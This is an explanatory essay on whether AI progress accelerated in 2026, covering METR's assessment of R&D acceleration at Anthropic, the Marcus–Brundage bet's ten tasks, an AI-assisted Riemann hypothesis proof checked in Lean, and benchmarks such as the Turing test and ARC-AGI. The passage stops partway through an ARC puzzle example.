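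Researchers have only rough ideas of what the exponents are. In November, Tom Davidson (2026) reconsidered the feedback in *Updates from METR report*, without putting numbers on it. He split it into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Given the evidence, he thought the first link looked much stronger than he had believed, and the other two only somewhat stronger. He concluded that an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

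### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The feedback may be weakest at the link from labour to total effort, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. AI can multiply the labour, but someone has to buy or free up the chips. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

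Those exponents change the top row of the table. If labour rises in proportion to *A* while the chips stay fixed, the 1 in the calculation falls to 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.05, and the doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, so progress barely accelerates. But if each doubling of *A* multiplies the available labour by four, the calculation becomes 1.1 minus 0.5, or 0.6, and the doublings take 12, 7.9 and 5.2 months. A shortage of chips can therefore almost eliminate the feedback or only weaken it, depending on how much research labour each improvement in the models adds.

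Some economists have held a stricter view, that labour and computing power cannot replace each other at all, so extra labour without extra chips would achieve almost nothing. Davidson thinks recent experience at Anthropic has refuted this, because progress there roughly doubled when research labour grew faster but computing power did not. He still considers it plausible that chips will become a limit a little later. He also says many new algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs, in which case researchers would have to wait for larger clusters however many ideas they had.

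Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work. Chip purchases can therefore increase AI's research labour more than the capacity to run the experiments that labour requires.

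### Automating part of the work

AI does not yet do all the work, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-up. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a research project go ten times faster and people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. A project that took 100 days would now take 28, with 20 days for the human part and 8 for the rest, which is about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI became, the speed-up could never exceed five, because the human part would still take 20 days.

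The gains grow as people do less of the work. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people would, automating 90 percent of the work makes the project 5.3 times faster, and automating all of it makes it ten times faster. A company could therefore see modest gains for a long time and then large ones when it automates the last few tasks.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this calculation can be too pessimistic, because people change what they do when part of their work becomes faster. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. If coding took half their time and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, engineers would have had no reason to more than double their code output, since the extra code would have been useless. In a standard economic model where code can partly replace other work, an eightfold rise implies that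 researchers are about 2.8 times as productive.

One reply to Kwa was that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas but doesn't find good ones any more often. Others at METR also disagree with his conclusion. His calculation also depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that the division of labour stays fixed. Measuring the models themselves is a better way to find out whether they are improving faster.

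### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time workers spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR had restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

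METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement behind this conclusion uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models of very different ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

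The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, which would make its own scores the better guide. Another possible explanation is that other companies sped up less. METR's finding of a doubling covers only one company, so it would be wrong to apply it to the whole field.

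Much of the acceleration was invisible from outside the labs. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which made it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone could make that argument from public models alone.

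The result is also limited to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are favoured by benchmarks because a program can score them. Models could improve twice as fast at these tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing research questions. The models that failed to match a human invention in Epoch's October experiment were developed during this same period of rapid progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Readers can't check how METR reached the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact the reasoning, Cotra reports. METR disclosed that the redactions covered a majority of the evidence it had found most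 informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

The explanation is believable, since competitors would want a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. But the redactions mean that outsiders can examine the size of the acceleration while relying on METR's judgement about its cause. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A reader of the full version might therefore be nearly as uncertain about the 80 percent figure as a reader of the public one.

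### What Anthropic had reported before

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

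The public wording accurately described the central estimate but hid how close it was to Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, ten days before Altman's podcast appearance. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

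An earlier risk report, published by Anthropic in February, had similar faults. METR (2026) found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR went on to investigate. Critics such as Hoque suspect AI companies of exaggerating because they sell the technology, but in a risk report, a company that wants to look safe has reason to understate the acceleration.

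In early November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Days later, in an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the decision was not based on what it had observed from current models.

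So Anthropic has declared its test passed without conceding that AI has already doubled its pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, read the public version as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. The two positions are close. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of that, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's report. On that estimate, Anthropic in October fell slightly short of the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling, but met it if the pace need only have doubled with AI as the plausible main cause.

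The public version of Epoch's index offers a weaker check. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the 169 of the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one release added more than four months' worth of progress at the old rate. The result was above the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. But the best score always rises in jumps as new models are released. If the pace across the field had doubled, the best score would rise by about 28 points in a year, and it will take several more releases to distinguish that from a single month of unusually large gains.

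### Chips, staff and luck

The most obvious rival explanation is more computing power, which critics raised early. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd urged caution in the spring of 2026, partly because Mythos was a single data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in computing power. METR later had more models to study, as well as the internal records. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

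A change in the mix of companies can also be mistaken for acceleration, as Todd's revenue figures show. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company was growing faster than before. An index of the best models could speed up in the same way if a company that had always improved quickly took the lead. This is a reason to track each developer separately, as METR did with Anthropic.

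Extra staff are a weaker explanation. METR examined Anthropic's headcount, and Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at about the same rate as before. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect, because ten researchers don't finish a series of steps ten times as fast as one when each step depends on the one before.

Tadepalli's explanation is the most serious, because it concerns computing power that METR's finding about training does not cover. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Some of the faster progress would then come from those extra chips. He calculates that accounting for them cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. The exponents in Greenblatt's model show roughly why. If labour and experimental computing power grow by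 the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli argues that his result does not depend on those exponents.

His argument also affects how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra reasons that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers, because models improve through larger training runs as well as better software. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. She then assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally and that only labour has had a boost. Labour must then increase by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a four- to ninefold boost to labour.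 Cotra rounds this up to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a boost of about twelvefold.

A tenfold boost is hard to reconcile with how much work people still do, because the calculation for partial automation implies they would have less than a tenth of the original work left. METR's criticism of the February survey also applies to the staff reports, since people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. If the chips for experiments increased in step with the labour, as Tadepalli supposes, researchers would need a boost of only about 2.5 to 3 times. AI could provide that by making 80 percent of the work ten times faster. This smaller boost seems more plausible, although it depends on a guess about how Anthropic divides up its chips.

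Anthropic could settle much of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how the company allocates computing power, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. Regular figures on computing power for experiments, going back before October 2025, would show whether Tadepalli is right.

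Progress may also have become easier for a while. Davidson thinks this explains some of the speed-up. His example is reinforcement learning, which companies found gave large gains for the effort they put in. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped to start the acceleration. Such gains last only until researchers have used up the new method.

### One step up, so far

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would double repeatedly, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Anthropic's record so far shows only an old rate and a faster new one, which is not yet an explosion. In a study that predates the November record, Epoch AI showed how to look for the difference. It fitted several kinds of curve to measures of AI ability, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, and curves that keep getting steeper. If the line with one bend fits best,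 progress has sped up once, whereas a steepening curve would mean that it is still accelerating. A year of data from one company, with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, is not enough to choose between them.

Even so, a pace that stays doubled would be more than a one-off gain. In the feedback equation, growth is *R*^*l*/*A*^*b*, so a single jump in research effort raises the growth rate only until ideas get harder to find. To stay at twice the old rate, a company needs its research effort to keep growing faster than before. Cotra similarly argues that because the human workforce grows at its old rate, AI has to contribute more each month to hold the new pace. If Anthropic is still improving its models twice as fast in late 2027, without a surge in computing power, the feedback will be at least as strong as in the middle row of the table.

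Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect much more. They now think AI will probably reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. One of their methods extends the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and still reaches that level by the end of 2027. Their fuller model, which includes the feedback, gives a median date of February 2027 if AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The date is later if they also assume a figure of 1.2 for May 2026. A forecast that changes so much with one uncertain number is weak evidence of an explosion.

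Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once that happens. He expects automation sooner because the models are better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. Readers of METR's report tended to merge the two conclusions, and Davidson is right to separate them. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

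By December 2026, AI had probably made progress measurably faster at one company, by a factor of about two, on tasks with clear answers. That meets Anthropic's threshold if AI is given generous credit for the speedup, but it is well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's framework. The private figure of 1.97 suggests that Anthropic was already close to a doubling when Altman made his claim, but he runs a different company, and no outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI. A second doubling of the pace in less time than the first would be better evidence of an explosion, provided the company also disclosed how many chips its researchers were using.

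## Can AI do the ten expert tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet?

Models could improve twice as fast as before and still fall far short of people, as Gary Marcus thinks they do. In his reply to Altman and Musk, he said that people can still switch AI off and that employers are rehiring, but his easiest argument to check is about what AI can do. Marcus considers the singularity a step beyond AGI, and he listed ten tasks, taken from an old bet, that an AGI should be able to do. By his count, AI in the summer of 2026 could do "no more than two".

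Gary Marcus made the bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the pass mark at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If AI reaches it, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At these ten-to-one odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone who thinks AI has more than a 10/11 chance, or about 91 percent, of passing. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning. Both men have promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only the choice of charity.

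A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. Developers may tailor a system to each task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges will assess what is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so a task that nobody has attempted for lack of commercial interest can still count in Brundage's favour.

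The table gives the tasks close to their original wording, with a provisional score for each. "Open" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| | Task | Score, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the twists, "know when to laugh", summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives | Open |
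| 2 | Read new mainstream novels, also without reviews, and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations", including what an ordinary reader would infer | Open, leaning yes |
| 3 | "Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries" of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious hallucinations (statements the AI has made up) | Open |
| 4 | "Learn and master the basics of almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | Open, leaning no |
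| 5 | "Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases" | Open |
| 6 | "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language specification or by talking with a non-expert; gluing existing libraries together does not count | Length yes, reliability open |
| 7 | With little or no human involvement, write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" | Not shown |
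| 8 | With little or no human involvement, write "Oscar-caliber screenplays" | Not shown |
| 9 | With little or no human involvement, make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" | Disputed |
| 10 | "Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and convert them into a form that a computer can verify | Probably met |

In 2026 Marcus presented all ten as things that an AGI as good as "the best human" should be able to do. But the original post describes only four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. It describes four others as within reach of ordinary adults and two as needing an expert's ability. It also leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

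### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence on the list comes from mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A month later OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Williams puts the number of significant results at 706. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, cites a count of 377 from *Quanta Magazine*, which reported that most took a single prompt.

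The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, came next. It concerns the function ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Under the hypothesis, every zero of this function lies on the line where the real part of *s* is ½, except for well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

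On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a function that has a zero repeated many times at each of them. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so there are at most *d*/*m* points. More repetition gives a tighter bound. But the usual way to detect a repeated zero is to take derivatives, and whole numbers don't have any.

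Alpöge had found two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a full setting that resembled the toy version. Those ideas led him and Claude to try chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one repeat of a zero. Claude proposed using √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, so a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge chose this suggestion as the one line that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

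The person therefore chose the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student, and found the analogy that made it approachable. He credits part of the inspiration to a result from OpenAI, in which he recognised Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. Claude supplied technical mastery that he lacked. He admits he has little command of the automorphic forms that the later steps depend on, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its end as 16 November, less than six weeks later.

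Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

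On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same checks as its predecessor, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Computers have checked the whole argument, but nobody, including Alpöge, understands all of it yet.

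Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had anything to do with AGI. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone, and an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. The history supports him on how much Alpöge contributed, but it is weaker evidence that Claude needed him, because a success with a guide doesn't show what would have happened without one. Marcus also called 250,000 pages of proof "hardly elegant". Alpöge, who had given that figure, later admitted that it was a joke and that the written version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

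Yaniv Romano, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, drew the opposite conclusion from mathematics months earlier. In The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, published on 27 July, he took Altman to mean that AI "has become better than us at solving problems" and saw good evidence for it in recent results. His example was weak evidence, because he said only that the problem ChatGPT had solved was impossible for a person "not highly trained" in such problems. The Riemann proof would have been much stronger evidence, since the best mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years. Even that proof supports his conclusion only under his own definition of the singularity, which involves no loss of prediction or control. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whose test requires AI to be good at everything, would reject that definition.

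Romano also warned of a "burden of verification", because models can produce thousands of results faster than mathematicians can check them. Lean has removed much of that burden, since it took about a day to establish that the Riemann proof was correct. Few other fields have a comparable tool, which matters for most of the tasks in the bet.

### Proofs, discoveries and programs

AI has come closest to completing the task of formalising published proofs. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) mentions that, apart from the Riemann proof, Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That theorem already had a written proof from the 1990s, so it fits the task better than the Riemann hypothesis, which had no published argument to convert.

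A footnote to the bet defines success as correctly converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are in the formal libraries or that take a limited amount of extra reading to reach. Even a system that converted 95 percent of papers correctly would have only a 36 percent chance of a perfect score (0.95 to the power 20). It would need about 97 percent reliability to have an even chance.

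The judges would also have to decide whether a conversion must follow the original argument. Torres summarises an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, but someone who asks a computer to check a published proof wants to know whether that proof works, and a different proof doesn't show that. AI could probably pass if the judges accept any valid proof. If they require the conversion to follow the original, they will need mathematicians to compare the two versions, and the outcome is less certain.

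Scientific discovery is harder to score because the work must be comparable to a Nobel Prize discovery and done with "little or no human involvement", and the best results each meet one condition more clearly than the other. The Riemann proof is surely important enough for any prize, but Alpöge's part in it was much too large to meet the second condition. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only a prompt, but few people would compare a typical one to a Nobel Prize discovery. The Navier–Stokes result comes closest to meeting both conditions, but an article that Williams cites puts OpenAI's spending on it in the millions of dollars, which would exceed the bet's allowance for computing.

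There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and a strict judge might want a discovery about the physical world. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold might qualify, since its developers had just won a Nobel for predicting protein structures. That would stretch the terms, because people designed AlphaFold for that one purpose. The requirement that a discovery be "paradigm-shifting" is another obstacle. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, Williams reports. Alpöge's description fits the second possibility, but other mathematicians have to understand the proof before they can say how much it changes mathematics. By August, Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician whose concerns led to the footnote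 on proofs, had conceded a separate bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

The 10,000 lines of code in the programming task no longer seem like many. Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that OpenAI and Mark Handley, a networking specialist at University College London, had recently used AI agents to rewrite the company's entire data centre protocol stack, the layers of software that let its machines communicate. But a rewrite is easier than the bet's task because the old program is an exact specification, so engineers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. In the bet, the AI works from a non-expert's description, which will leave things out, and part of the job is to notice what is missing.

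The short version of the Riemann proof is also a program of far more than 10,000 lines, and Rubinstein reports that six proof checkers all accepted it. In that narrow sense AI has already written long, bug-free code. But Lean rejects any proof with a gap, and no equivalent tool can check whether a booking system does what its owner wanted. Another reader of the bet complained that line count is a poor measure of difficulty, because a compiler is much harder to write than a website of the same length. Two reasonable judges could pick different test programs and reach opposite verdicts.

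### Reliability and taste

Much of the remaining list depends on reliability. A single good obituary or clean legal brief proves little, and a reader objected at the time that the bet seemed "open to cherry picking" because it does not require AI to repeat its successes. The mathematics task avoids this problem with its sample of 20, and the judges could apply the same idea to novels, obituaries and briefs. They should also consider the budget, because a developer with ten person-weeks and $1 million could build a program that looks up every case a brief cites and rejects the brief if any don't exist. The program would catch invented cases but not real cases that fail to support the argument, and it would not make the brief persuasive.

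Understanding novels is probably the easiest of these tasks for a language model, since everything it needs is in the text. Metaculus forecasters gave a 99 percent chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030. Films are harder, because the model must also follow images, sound and timing, and people disagree about what some films mean. Readers raised the ending of *No Country for Old Men*, which leaves it unclear whether a character dies. Marcus replied that in such cases he would accept "hard to say" as a great answer if the AI gave considerations on each side. That seems right, but it leaves a lot to the judges' discretion.

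The evidence on games is less encouraging. Agents in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* trials played much worse than an expert, though the bet requires only the basics of a game. But picking up an unfamiliar game quickly requires learning from experience, an ability Nick Bostrom thinks current AI lacks.

Prize-worthy books and screenplays pose a different problem, because no program can score them and critics disagree. One reader proposed giving judges a mixture of award-winning and AI-written works they had never seen, and passing the AI if the judges grouped one of its texts with the winners. This would hide who wrote each work, but it would also reward quantity. If a model writes a thousand screenplays and an editor submits the best one, the editor has supplied much of the judgment, and the work no longer meets the condition of little human involvement. In a fairer test, the model would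 choose which of its scripts to enter.

Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of how such a trial would go. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The experiments it covers include simulated vending machine businesses and a real café where an AI manager handles staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Writing a novel is messy in this sense because the writer gets no signal halfway through that the book is working.

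### Does Marcus's count still stand?

"No more than two" is probably too low for December 2026. Formalising proofs should count. Understanding novels and writing long programs are good candidates, and a judge who gave weight to Navier–Stokes might add scientific discovery. A strict panel that demanded near-perfect reliability could still count only one or two. Marcus has not said which tasks he counted in the summer, and his post on the Riemann proof gives no new total, so nobody can check where his judgement differs.

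Brundage is nevertheless a long way from winning. He loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it cannot write prize-worthy books or screenplays, it would have to pass all the others by the end of 2027, including those on video games and Nobel-level discovery.

### What the score would mean for the singularity

Marcus's reasoning is valid for the machine that I. J. Good described, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could do all ten tasks, so one clear failure is enough to show that it doesn't exist, even if AI could do eight or nine of them. But for several of the tasks, there is so far only a lack of proof that AI can do them, which is not a clear failure.

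An intelligence explosion confined to AI research, however, requires only the skills that AI research uses. Suppose a model can write long programs, formalise proofs and make important discoveries but fails the other seven tasks. It would score three out of ten and Brundage would lose the bet, yet it might be able to design its successor. A model that passed everything except long programs and discoveries would score eight and win him the bet, but it would be little use in an AI laboratory. The total score therefore cannot show whether such an explosion has begun, and the results for long programs and discoveries are much more informative.

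The main disagreement is whether skill in mathematics carries over to AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Marcus replies that the proof depended on the proof checker Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines built over years, and that few fields have anything similar. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little else. That comparison is unfair, because Claude is a general model that also writes most of Anthropic's code, but Marcus has a stronger point about how few fields have such tools for checking work.

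Results in AI research are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to check than the quality of a novel. Much of the research produces a score, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but a score is a weaker check than a proof. A model can attempt a proof ten thousand times without risking a false success, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. A useless training method can score well by luck when it is rerun, as in Epoch AI's invention experiment. Yudkowsky's forecast is most plausible for work where researchers can design tests that are hard to pass without a real improvement, such as speeding up code without changing its output, and least plausible for choosing what to study.

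A system that passed would exceed some definitions of AGI and fall short of others. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Several readers objected that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-level book or make a Nobel-level discovery, so a system that did both would be well beyond the human-level reasoning that Live Science calls AGI. No single person could do all ten tasks. Marcus's stricter definition includes physical skills, none of which the list tests. A pass would not establish superintelligence either, because the hardest tasks require AI only to equal the best people in a field. Marcus places the singularity a step beyond AGI, so he could accept that AI had done all ten tasks without conceding that the singularity had begun.

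## What do benchmark scores show?

Marcus and Brundage left the judging of their ten tasks to a panel, and two fair panels could reach different totals. Benchmarks leave less room for disagreement because researchers fix the tasks and scoring rules before testing a model. Live Science turned to benchmarks as a more objective measure of machine intelligence than people's impressions, and discussed the Turing test, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. The Remote Labor Index is a useful addition because it consists of paid freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary work.

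| Benchmark | What the score counts | Human baseline | Summer 2026 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Conversations in which the judge takes the machine for the person | 50%, if the judge cannot tell them apart | None quoted | 73% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Success at unfamiliar games, and how few actions it took | Close to 100% | 30.2% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions answered correctly | None for the whole exam | 63.8% | 65.0% |
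| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as a paid professional did them | 100%, by definition | 15.8% | 41.3% |

### Fooling the judge

Alan Turing described the Turing test in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

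For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version of the test in which a judge had five minutes to tell one person from one machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones could probably do at least as well. Live Science gave no pass rate, reporting only that researchers have claimed for years that AI passes the test reliably.

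Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He argued that what it takes to convince people changes over time, and that typed text gives a very limited view of intelligence. Jones and Bergen's results support him. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 percent when it wasn't, though the model's abilities were the same. They also chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, 23 percent of the time.

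Better judges would answer part of this objection. A specialist with an hour could set puzzles and return to earlier answers, which is a much harder test to pass than small talk. But sharper judges make another fault worse, which is that a machine has to hide any ability that people lack in order to pass. If it multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly, the judge would know it was a machine. The Turing test therefore cannot detect an AI that exceeds humans, as several definitions of the singularity require.

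### Learning rules that nobody states

ARC-AGI does not use human judges. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs it to test whether an AI can learn a new skill from very little information. The first version uses grids of coloured squares. For each puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The following pair is from a public practice puzzle, where ■ is a coloured square and · is a black one. The gaps in the output are only for readability.

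```
Input        Output

■ · ■        ■ · ■   · · ·   ■ · ■
· · ·        · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
· ■ ·        · ■ ·   · · ·   · ■ ·

             · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
             · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
             · · ·   · · ·   · · ·

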